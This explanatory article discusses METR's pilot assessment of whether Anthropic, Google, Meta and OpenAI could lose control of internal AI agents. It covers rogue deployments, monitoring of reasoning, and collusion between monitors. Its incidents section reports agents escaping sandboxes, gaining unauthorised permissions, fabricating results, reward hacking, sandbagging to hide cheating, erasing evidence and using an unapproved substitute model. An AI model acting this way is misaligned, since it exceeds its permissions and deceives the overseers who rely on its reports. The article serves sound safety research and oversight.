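# METR's Frontier Risk Report for February to March 2026: could AI companies lose control of their own agents?

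## What METR assessed, and on what terms

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a public assessment of whether four AI companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, could lose control of the AI agents working inside them. An agent is an AI model with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that carries out a task over many steps with little direction from a person. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their developers' intentions and the developers cannot reliably stop or correct them. METR published the assessment as a pilot on 19 May 2026. It concluded that agents at these companies could plausibly have started a small operation without anyone's knowledge, but could not have kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down.

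METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research and pronounced "meter", is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. According to *Updates*, METR's dated list of its posts, it began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center, and took its present name when it became a separate organisation in late 2023. METR says it studies the most advanced agents to understand whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Outside the field it is best known for its chart of time horizons, which tracks the length of tasks that AI models can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

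### Internal deployment and rogue deployment

Internal deployment is an AI company's use of its own models for its own work, including models it has not released to the public. By early 2026, agents were doing significant engineering work at AI companies, according to METR's *Progress Report March - June 2026* (2026). Such agents work close to the code, computing capacity and security systems that a company's next models depend on.

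METR's central concept is the rogue deployment, which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to run a batch of experiments overnight. The agent finishes the batch, but it also starts several copies of itself on the same machines and sets them to work on something nobody requested. In the morning the engineer sees that the task is complete and doesn't notice that the copies are still running. Those copies are a rogue deployment even if their work is harmless and they never leave the company's computers, because the definition depends on human knowledge and permission. An agent that misbehaves while an engineer is watching and can stop it is not a rogue deployment, however bad its behaviour.

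The copies in this example might not last long, because someone could notice the unexplained use of the machines, look into it and end the processes. METR therefore also asked how robust a rogue deployment would be, meaning how well it would withstand detection, investigation and attempts to shut it down. A deployment that survives only until the next routine check is much less dangerous than one that survives a company-wide search, and METR's verdict depends on this distinction.

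METR sorted its evidence on both questions into means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions agents could take, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed given the company's safeguards. A rogue deployment is plausible only if all three are present, so strong evidence that any one is missing would be reassuring even if the other two appear to be present.

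### Why companies and not single models

AI safety testers usually examine one model shortly before its public release. METR had argued since at least January 2025, in a post on the dangers of models before deployment, that this was not an adequate way to manage risk. It explained why in its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. Two of the dangers that most concerned METR, the automation of AI research and the spread of self-copying AI systems outside human control, can arise before a model is released. A test timed to the release comes too late for these dangers, and a model that the company never releases may never get such a test.

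Whether a rogue deployment succeeds depends partly on the model's abilities and partly on what permissions the company gives its agents, what records it keeps, and how it monitors them, meaning how people or automated systems review the agents' actions and reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Two companies could therefore run the same model and face quite different risks, and one company's risk can change in a month without a new model. For this reason, METR assessed companies rather than individual models and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically. In its June 2026 progress report, METR called this approach "much more promising" for misalignment, the problem of AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend, than assessing a single model at release. It added that the breadth of analysis and depth of access had let it state a bound on risk without the caveats that earlier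 projects had needed.

The idea grew out of a narrower exercise. For its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025, METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that the answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities and monitoring results were not misleading. A developer may know that something about a model's training makes its test scores unreliable, but an outside tester cannot tell this from the scores alone. METR wanted to extend this kind of exchange to the whole industry.

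METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) announced a new workstream to regularly assess whether the frontier AI industry as a whole, meaning the developers of the most capable models, posed a significant near-term risk from loss of control. METR planned to assess each company as an entity and then combine the results into a public report. At first, it would draw on real-world impacts, evaluations of the most advanced models, extrapolation, and information requested from the companies. The pilot began about three months later. METR researchers Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra led it, according to *Landmark new METR report*, a podcast episode from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours.

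### From access to publication

The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR's conclusions describe the companies during those four weeks, not when the report was published about nine weeks later. The gap matters because METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months. It tentatively planned a second round for late 2026.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models at the time, including their raw chains of thought. A chain of thought is the text in which a model reasons before it acts or answers, and "raw" means the unedited text rather than a summary. Raw chains of thought are among the most useful things a company can provide for assessing a model's motives, since the same action may follow from an honest mistake or from a plan to mislead, and the reasoning may show which.

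The companies also gave METR roughly three kinds of non-public information: the capabilities of the models they had shared, the ways they used and monitored AI internally, and trends in the pace of their progress. METR combined this with its own evaluations of the shared models and of public ones, with system cards (developers' descriptions of a new model's abilities and risks), and with other public literature. It also drew on a separate exercise in which a METR researcher spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring from the inside. An Anthropic employee had initiated that collaboration independently of the risk assessment. The pilot included no similar exercise at the other three companies, so the evidence on monitoring was deeper for Anthropic than for the others.

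METR also had to be careful internally with the secrets of four competitors. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), published on 17 February, the day after the window opened, sets out six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, or even which developer METR is working with, and they refer to it by codename.

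METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report on that basis. METR sent the participants a draft one week before the planned publication date. It says it did this as a courtesy and to give notice, not to seek approval, though it did make minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to comments.

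Under the agreements, a company could keep particular pieces of its own information out of the public report, but it had no right to approve the report. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, which required METR to submit certain evaluation reports to companies for review and approval.

### The limits METR admits

METR says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. The largest concession was that any participant could withdraw, for any reason and without public notice, at any point before it approved the release of non-public information. The private reports came before that approval, so a company could in principle have read METR's findings about itself and then left. The four named companies stayed to the end, but under these terms METR could not have disclosed in the published report that another company had withdrawn.

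Redaction was the second limit. In a redaction summary statement at the start of the report, METR says that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report explicitly notes otherwise. This assurance is useful but narrow, because companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR flagged a redaction only if it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it concedes was subjective. Several details that METR says supported its key claims were left out without any note, so the public case for those claims is somewhat weaker than the case METR had.

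METR's work relies on good relations with the companies, and it acknowledges that this affected the design of the pilot, including the silent exit, as well as smaller decisions. It says it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and in some cases left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the core assessment. It also tried not to invite salient comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

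That last choice probably made participation easier, since no company wants to be ranked last. It also makes the report less useful to readers. METR found that the monitoring systems it examined varied in quality, and a regulator or an employee of one of the companies would want to know which systems were weak and who ran them.

### Can an evaluator depend on the companies it evaluates?

One objection is that METR enters a company only by invitation and needs to be invited again. A reader commenting beneath METR's summary wrote that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." On this view, the limits METR admits result from a voluntary system in which the evaluator learns to anticipate what its hosts will tolerate. METR replies that it stands by its claims and conclusions even in light of these considerations. It also says that future assessments, by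 METR or anyone else, should have clearer standards for what the assessor and the public get to see.

METR depends on AI companies mainly for access, which it cannot buy elsewhere. Its funding comes from donors, and it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It accepts no compensation for its evaluations, though METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* discloses that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have provided access and tokens (free use of their models) for evaluations, research and engineering. For years, METR had access only informally. In a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it described its early pre-deployment work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots and said that it did not yet have formal arrangements with access commitments.

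If METR's dependence on the companies distorted the result, it would most likely have made the result milder. Pressure from the companies therefore cannot easily explain the finding that agents could plausibly start a rogue deployment, which is unwelcome to them. The finding that agents could not make such a deployment highly robust suits the companies better, so readers have to place more trust in METR's judgement of evidence that they can see only in part.

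Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues against relying on such trust. Writing in her own name four months after the report she had co-led, she points out that the science of loss-of-control risk is young and has no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Nor do companies make standardised claims that an auditor could simply verify. If the methods were settled, readers could accept an auditor's conclusions without seeing the evidence, but until then other researchers need the evidence itself to argue about what it means, and safety standards cannot develop out of opaque judgement. Even an honest redaction summary statement requires readers to rely on the kind of trust that she considers insufficient.

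### Terms elsewhere

METR's other work in 2026 offers some evidence of how it behaves under different terms, and three engagements with Anthropic are the most instructive. On 8 May, eleven days before the Frontier Risk Report, METR published a review of the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February risk report, in which the company argues that the risks from its models are acceptable. Anthropic shared a non-public supplement for this review. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the supplement's contents, which include an internal review of the risk report and some results of internal monitoring for signs that AI was accelerating the company's research. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed a section of the August edition in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. In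 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a much larger study of how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

| Engagement | What METR worked from | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 (METR) | Most capable internal models with raw chains of thought, and non-public information, from four companies | Companies could redact their own non-public information or exit silently; they could not veto the report. METR flagged only redactions it judged highly relevant |
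| Review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, May 2026 (METR) | The risk report, a non-public supplement, and some non-public information that Anthropic had shared for an earlier review | METR published two versions: one on the report as received, one anticipating Anthropic's corrections |
| Review of part of Anthropic's August risk report, October 2026 (Jurkovic and colleagues) | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions |
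| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 (METR) | About 11 weeks of work with internal data, and staff interviews | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had. Conclusions free; most of the key evidence redacted |

The May review is the best evidence against the charge that METR goes easy on its hosts. METR did not think that the risk report adequately supported its conclusion. It criticised the small sample and the framing of a staff survey that Anthropic relied on, and pointed out that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It published these criticisms while Anthropic was taking part in the pilot. However, other evidence led METR to agree with the report's conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe by this route was very low. The review therefore shows that METR is willing to call a company's reasoning inadequate,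 but calling its models dangerous would strain the relationship more.

In October, Anthropic held a formal power of veto but did not use it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that they made minor changes in response to the company's feedback when it reviewed the text, but that none of their conclusions changed. They also describe the review as relatively lightweight, since it rested on Anthropic's own document and the company had less to protect.

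In the November assessment, METR had access to far more evidence than before but could publish far less of it. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team examined performance data for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing figures, and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees, but still lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also cautioned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, which makes the loss worse because other researchers cannot reinterpret data they have not seen.

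Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who leads much of the company's safety work, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote, "We redacted a lot", and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was studying. This argument is somewhat persuasive for details about what speeds up research. It applies less easily to the evidence in the Frontier Risk Report, much of which concerns misbehaviour by agents, although publishing details of weak monitoring raises a separate security problem.

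The terms at Anthropic were changing by then. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public without revealing what they cover. The November assessment began before this arrangement and is separate from it.

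These terms would close some of the gaps in the pilot, mainly METR's weak position in contesting redactions, but the company would still choose its evaluator. Other evaluators at Anthropic start on a lower tier, where they need the company's approval to publish. CNA cites experts who say that letting companies pick their own reviewers still threatens independence.

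## What the agents could do, and what stood in their way

METR asked whether agents had the means to start a rogue deployment and whether they had the means to make it robust. The answers differ because agents' abilities in early 2026 were very uneven. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents that completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but did significantly worse on tasks that required strategic judgment, stealth or anticipating an adversary.

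### The evidence on capability

METR drew on several kinds of evidence. The companies told it how they used agents internally. It used six benchmarks (standard sets of scored tasks), four of which were its own. It also used its research on how well benchmark results carry over to real work. It set agents eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. Finally, it considered public information about agents' performance in the real world and what it calls noteworthy absences of evidence, presumably things people would have seen by then if agents had been more capable.

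No single source of evidence would have been enough. Benchmarks allow exact comparisons but favour tasks with clear answers. The open-ended challenges are closer to real work, but there are only eight. The companies know most about how agents perform in practice, but they have an interest in how the results look.

The agents' strongest results came on MirrorCode, a joint benchmark from METR and the research organisation Epoch AI. An agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language, without access to the source code, the instructions that programmers wrote to produce the original. If the program converts documents from one format to another, for example, the agent has to work out what it does with each kind of input, including awkward cases such as an empty document, and then design a new program that does the same. METR found that current agents could complete MirrorCode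 tasks that would take humans weeks.

This is an impressive result, but the task is unusually well specified. The new version is correct if it gives the same output as the original program for the same input. Few jobs that take a person weeks have such a complete specification, so an agent that can do this one may not be able to do others that take as long.

According to 80,000 Hours, the most capable models METR examined also completed almost all of its other software tasks, including some that would take a professional 10 or 20 hours. Some apparent successes on long tasks turned out to be cheating, so the raw scores overstate what the agents could do honestly.

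### Checkable work and judgment

Agents did best on tasks where progress is easy to check. METR's examples are recreating programs, finding security vulnerabilities, and optimisation, such as making a program run faster. An agent can test a suspected vulnerability by trying to gain access through it, and can time a program to see whether it has become faster. This lets the agent make many small attempts and keep whatever helps, which is called hill-climbing. In a passage that 80,000 Hours quotes, METR wrote that agents "seemed much weaker in domains that made hill-climbing difficult or risky".

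The way developers train models helps explain this pattern. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that led to success. The method works best when a computer can score the attempts, as it often can in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* documents faster progress on several measures since the first reasoning models in 2024, but cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks where correctness is harder to verify.

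Making money is harder to practise this way. 80,000 Hours describes a test in which Anthropic's model Opus 4.7 had $5,000, four days of internet access and instructions to make as much money as possible. It made $0 across four runs.

The goal of this test was clear and the money was easy to count at the end, but the agent had little feedback along the way. It had to choose a product or service, judge who would want it, set a price and reach those people before it could learn whether the plan was any good. If nobody paid, it couldn't easily tell which decision was wrong, and each new attempt used up part of the four days. By contrast, an agent that writes a faulty program can usually correct it and try again within seconds.

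Four runs is a small sample, and a capable person without existing customers might also earn nothing in four days. A comparison with humans under the same conditions would make the result easier to interpret. Even so, the result counts against the assumption that agents that are good at long programming tasks are also good at long tasks in general.

Another organisation, Andon Labs, saw similar problems when it put an AI in charge of a shop in San Francisco. According to 80,000 Hours, the AI bought 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff toilet and put them on sale to customers. Its scheduling mistakes also forced the shop to close for three days. Avoiding these mistakes required no specialist knowledge, and most human managers would have seen the problems before acting.

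An agent hiding from an investigator gets even worse feedback than one running a shop. It can't safely test whether its concealment works, because a failed test may expose it. If nobody reacts, it still doesn't know whether it has escaped notice or is being watched. Agents made obvious mistakes when METR examined how they handled such situations. Some gave incoherent justifications, and some checked on their own sabotage in ways that drew a monitor's attention.

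METR also tested whether models could tell good plans from bad ones. One of its researchers collected 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for subverting Anthropic's monitoring, and the best internal Anthropic models scored near chance on the set. A 32-item test can't rule out a slight ability to tell them apart, but it would have revealed a strong one. Models that can't recognise a good strategy would probably struggle even more to invent one.

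### Starting a deployment and sustaining one

Starting a small rogue deployment mostly required skills that agents already had. 80,000 Hours lists three: taking roughly as much computing capacity as the human user could access, setting it up to run agents, and hiding this from casual oversight. The first two are ordinary engineering, and the agent can quickly tell whether each step worked.

Agents may also need very little extra access. Many employees at technology companies let agents act with the employee's permissions and without asking for approval at each step, because frequent requests slow the work down. Such an agent might not have to break into anything. The resulting deployment could still be small. The METR researcher who tested monitoring at Anthropic thought an unnoticed setup might have the capacity to run about one copy of an existing frontier model.

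Keeping such a deployment going for weeks would be much harder. The agents would have to understand what was monitoring them, keep incriminating thoughts out of their written reasoning, preserve their access, and communicate with backup copies without leaving suspicious traces. Companies also have cloud logs, billing records and network monitoring, any of which might reveal unexplained activity. Once someone investigated, the agents' account of their work would have to match all these records.

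Even a low error rate becomes a serious problem over so many steps. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent handles each step correctly 95% of the time and that any mistake exposes it. It would get through three steps undetected about 86% of the time, but through 60 steps less than 5% of the time. The same agent could often finish a 60-step programming project, because a mistake there rarely ends the project. Agents could therefore be excellent at engineering and still be poor at running a secret operation.

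This protection depends on a weakness that the companies are trying to remove. They want models that can form a strategy, notice when it is failing and adjust it, because those abilities would make agents far more useful for legitimate work. 80,000 Hours considers it unclear whether more of the current training will produce these abilities or whether developers will need new data and methods.

### Why monitors can read an agent's plans

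Opportunity depends on whether a company would notice an attempt and stop it in time. METR concluded that monitoring AI agents' reasoning was likely to work, because the most advanced models relied on natural-language reasoning for hard tasks.

A language model typically does a limited amount of computation for each small piece of text it produces. To solve a problem in which each step depends on the last, it can write down intermediate results and build on them, much as a person does long division on paper. This written reasoning is called its chain of thought. Using information about the models' internal design, METR found that each company's most capable model could not carry out long step-by-step reasoning without a chain of thought. An agent planning to survive an investigation would probably need such reasoning, and a monitor with access to the chain of thought could read the plan.

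METR also looked at how models performed on four benchmarks when they could not reason in writing first. The less a model can do under these conditions, the less able it is to plan something difficult without writing the plan down. A model may still be able to take short or simple actions without writing down why.

Written reasoning is useful to a monitor only if it reflects what the model is doing. The companies told METR that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look clear and readable. Such training might teach a model to write plausible explanations that have little to do with its decisions, so readable reasoning is better evidence without it.

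These statements came from the companies themselves, and the word "intentionally" leaves open that training shaped the reasoning by accident. METR also drew on experiments on how misleading AI reasoning can be, and the companies described misleading reasoning they had observed. The evidence supports METR's cautious conclusion that monitoring is likely to work, but not a claim that the reasoning is always honest.

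### The monitoring the companies had

METR found that real monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied, and some attempts to disable or fool them could succeed. In the embedded exercise at Anthropic, a human tester found weaknesses. METR judged that current models would find these very hard to exploit, partly because a model would have to plan the attempt in writing that monitors could read.

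A monitor can be useful even if it misses some actions. The tester thought that Anthropic's monitoring was not highly likely to detect any particular rogue action. However, a model would need to take many actions to achieve anything meaningful, and he estimated that a deeply misaligned one would be caught within a few days, or weeks at most. By then it might have inserted vulnerabilities to make later sabotage easier, but he expected the company to find and reverse most of them. This is one expert's estimate for one company, and Anthropic was fixing problems as they were found.

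Companies generally use their own models as monitors. Rob Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours episode, raises his own concern that a model willing to sabotage its developer might also be willing to cover for a copy of itself. A company can test for such collusion by showing the monitor invented examples of misbehaviour. The company knows it has a problem if the monitor fails to flag them, and otherwise has some evidence that the monitor would flag real cases too, provided it can't tell invented cases from real ones. Wiblin says that companies mostly did not yet regard collusion as an issue and were not running such tests at scale.

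Other safeguards don't depend on recognising bad behaviour. At Anthropic and OpenAI, two users had to approve access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and would let someone run it elsewhere. An agent with one employee's permissions therefore couldn't obtain the weights without persuading or deceiving someone else. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, but in May 2026 it was uncertain whether the rule was in place. Wiblin knew of no such protection at Meta.

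### How capabilities had changed by November 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 suggests that capabilities were improving much faster than in previous years. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate, The Indian Express reports. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR estimated that progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times possible.

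METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed that this figure was uncertain. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR also found that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important stages of model training without human help. Anthropic's researchers mainly used models as assistants, though METR saw signs that models would soon contribute more with full autonomy.

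Employees' own estimates were much higher. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them around 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence, because staff had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

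METR acknowledged significant uncertainty about how to interpret the evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted. The index may exaggerate the real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

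Agents' results on everyday work at OpenAI were more modest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that their success rate on research tasks requiring two to four hours of human work rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% of the time at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. The low rate for writing this code doesn't fit neatly with the contrast between checkable work and judgment, since programmers can test much of it. Real software has to fit into large existing systems, which may be difficult even when each part is easy to check.

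In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues from similar data that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. Benchmarks need tasks that a computer can mark as pass or fail, which excludes much of the messiness of real work. He also finds that the gap is growing. From June to October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time rose far more slowly than extrapolating METR's chart would predict.

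Naam's argument is a good reason not to read time horizons as forecasts of automation, but it is less reassuring about rogue deployments. An engineer would find an agent with a 35% success rate unreliable, but a company may run very many agents, and starting a small deployment requires only one success if the failures go unnoticed. A low success rate offers more protection against a long operation, which would require repeated successes.

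METR has since tried to measure the harder kinds of work directly. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented new evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding.

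In one of the new tasks, models had to design AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations and was not surprised that the models struggled with open-ended tasks, but said that a fuller understanding would require much more work. Neither task tests stealth, and both results come from public models, so they do not show whether the companies' unreleased models had become better at hiding.

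## Whether the agents would attempt harm

An agent with the skill to start a rogue deployment, and a gap in the safeguards that would let it, might still never try, so the risk also depends on motive. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely overstepped their limits or deceived people to finish, or to appear to finish. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

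### The 44 incidents

Much of the evidence comes from 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the main kinds: escaping from sandboxes (sealed-off test environments), gaining permissions nobody had granted, fabricating results and covering their tracks. METR took the incidents from public reports such as system cards, private reports by the companies, and cases of cheating in its own tests.

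METR placed each incident on two scales. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond the limits its user intended, for example by getting around a safeguard or using resources without permission. Deceptiveness is what the agent did to avoid detection or conceal evidence, such as lying to the user, discouraging questions about a false claim or erasing records. An agent that breaks out of a sandbox and openly reports it would rank high for overreach and low for deceptiveness, while one that stays in the sandbox but invents its results would rank low for overreach and high for deceptiveness. Incidents that rank high on both scales matter most here, because a rogue deployment exceeds what anyone permitted and lasts only while nobody notices it.

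80,000 Hours describes some typical cases. One agent that had to make a program run faster instead disabled the test's stopwatch, so that the program appeared impossibly fast. Another had to recreate a program from scratch, and tried to make its version secretly run the original and pass on the answers. Both are examples of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task without doing what its designers wanted.

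Some agents also hid what they had done. A model that had obtained the answer key to its test submitted an imperfect answer, reasoning that a perfect score might give it away. Futurism reports that an internal OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use particular software and then erased evidence of how it had reached its answer. In a case from Anthropic, researchers found that while a model was removing evidence that it had cheated, its internal activity showed patterns they associate with strategic manipulation. These cases are hard to explain as misunderstandings, because an agent has little reason to hide a method it considers acceptable.

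### An account with no credit

In the case that 80,000 Hours considers most relevant to rogue deployments, Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had instructions to solve a problem using GPT-3.5, a much older OpenAI model, and a password for an account that provided access to it. The account had run out of credit. Opus 4.6 wrote in its reasoning that the instructions called for GPT-3.5, but that the scorer tested only the output and not how the agent had produced it. Without breaking into any system, it then searched online for someone offering a free AI model and used that one.

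An honest agent would have stopped and reported that the account was empty. Someone could then have added credit or changed the task, but the agent would probably have failed the task as it stood.

The harm was trivial, but the case is important because the agent lacked a resource it needed, found a substitute that nobody had approved, and treated the instruction as optional because nobody would check. If an agent inside an AI company reasoned the same way about spare computing capacity and used it to run more agents, the result would be a small rogue deployment. The agent could do this without any hostility to the company or any plan beyond finishing its task.

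### What a collection of incidents can show

A single well-documented incident is enough to show that a behaviour occurs, which rules out the view that agents break rules only when a researcher has set them up to do so. The details also help people design safeguards. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points to aviation and healthcare as models, describing how their reporting systems collect extensive data on accidents and near misses, which investigators use to review single cases and look for patterns across many.

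METR's collection of 44 incidents is better suited to reviewing single cases. It can't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, because nobody knows how many runs passed without incident. The incidents are also not a random sample. METR's own tests were unusually hard, which probably increased the amount of cheating, and companies chose which private incidents to report. An agent that successfully concealed its actions would not appear. A company with many incidents on the chart may simply have looked harder or been more open than the others.

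### How often agents cheat

The highest rate comes from METR's testing, where Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at one programming task once the task was hard enough. This figure counts attempts to cheat whether or not they worked. METR wrote that agents often cheated on its hardest tasks in "flagrant and elaborate ways that we believe humans would not consider".

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model lied about completing it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. On Apollo's other tests of covert action, in which a model strategically hides or misrepresents important information, GPT-5.5 did nothing deceptive. The increase is large, but these results don't show a steady trend, because it appeared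 on only one task and the rate had fallen slightly between the two earlier models.

OpenAI also tried to estimate how GPT-5.5 would behave in everyday work. It took records of its staff's coding sessions with agents, cut them off partway through, and had the model continue from there with simulated tools. An automated monitor graded each continuation from 0 to 4 for misaligned behaviour. It gave a grade of 3 in 0.01% of cases and never gave a 4. Most of the flagged behaviour was minor. GPT-5.5 sometimes ignored limits on which code it could change, treated existing work as its own, or took action when the user had only asked a question.

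This is much more reassuring than 80%, but the test has limits. The monitor graded only the final turn of each session, so the test would probably miss misbehaviour that develops over many steps, and OpenAI found that the monitor could underrate unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. If a company's agents took a hypothetical one million such turns a day, a rate of 0.01% would also mean that about 100 of them reached grade 3.

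### Why difficulty matters so much

Task difficulty helps explain the gap between these rates. Suppose that an agent can cheat its way past a scorer 30% of the time. If honest work succeeds 90% of the time, cheating is the worse choice. If honest work succeeds only 5% of the time, cheating is six times as likely to earn a pass. On an impossible task, cheating is the only way to pass. An agent that has learned to maximise its chance of passing would therefore look honest on easy tasks and dishonest on hard ones, even though its goal stayed the same.

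This makes average rates a poor guide to internal deployment. AI companies want agents to take on their hardest engineering problems, some of which will turn out to have no solution. The staff who assign these problems may not know which ones in advance, so they can't tell which sessions are riskiest.

Cheating also distorts measurements of ability. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it estimated the model's time horizon at 11 hours or 270 hours, depending on how it counted the cheating, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

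### How training could produce the motive

In reinforcement learning, a scorer can reward only what it detects. Over thousands of practice attempts at speeding up programs, the agent with the stopwatch might interfere with the timing a few times by chance. If the scorer accepts the results, it rewards those attempts as outstanding successes, and training makes similar behaviour more likely, even though the developer wanted programs that were actually faster. The US standards agency NIST points out that agents able to run code have many more ways to find such unintended solutions.

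Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours argues that this is why developers can't easily train the behaviour away, even now that it is well known. They can penalise the cheats they catch, but each one they miss reinforces cheating. They will probably miss more as tasks become harder to check. Training also discourages giving up. METR's Ajeya Cotra tells Patel in *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* that the agents involved had been trained to be very persistent, even at tasks that looked impossible.

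Wiblin considers the need for more computing power the main reason that a model in mid-2026 might start a rogue deployment. In tests and in real work, agents usually have a fixed allowance of computing power, and they fail if they use it up before they finish. More would let an agent make more attempts, run longer experiments or divide the work among copies of itself. This would help with almost any task, so an agent would not need an unusual goal to have this motive.

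The account fits the incidents well, but nobody has shown which training produced which behaviour. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, METR called for investigations into this question. The Decoder reports that METR wanted independent researchers to be able to rerun the models, search the training data for similar episodes and, ideally, test the effect of removing parts of that data. Until someone does this work, particular cases may have other explanations. For example, a model that falsely reports success may have learned to mislead its scorer, or it may be bad at judging its own work.

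### The objection to "rogue"

Several critics object that this vocabulary treats software as a person. Ahmed argues in *‘Going rogue’* (2026) that the vocabulary suits AI companies, because human responsibility seems to disappear if the public believes that agents act autonomously. He quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who said that in one case involving Anthropic the agents were "just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". The economist Christian Catalini, quoted in Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026), sees no evil intent in such behaviour and thinks that human-like descriptions hide the fact that training causes it.

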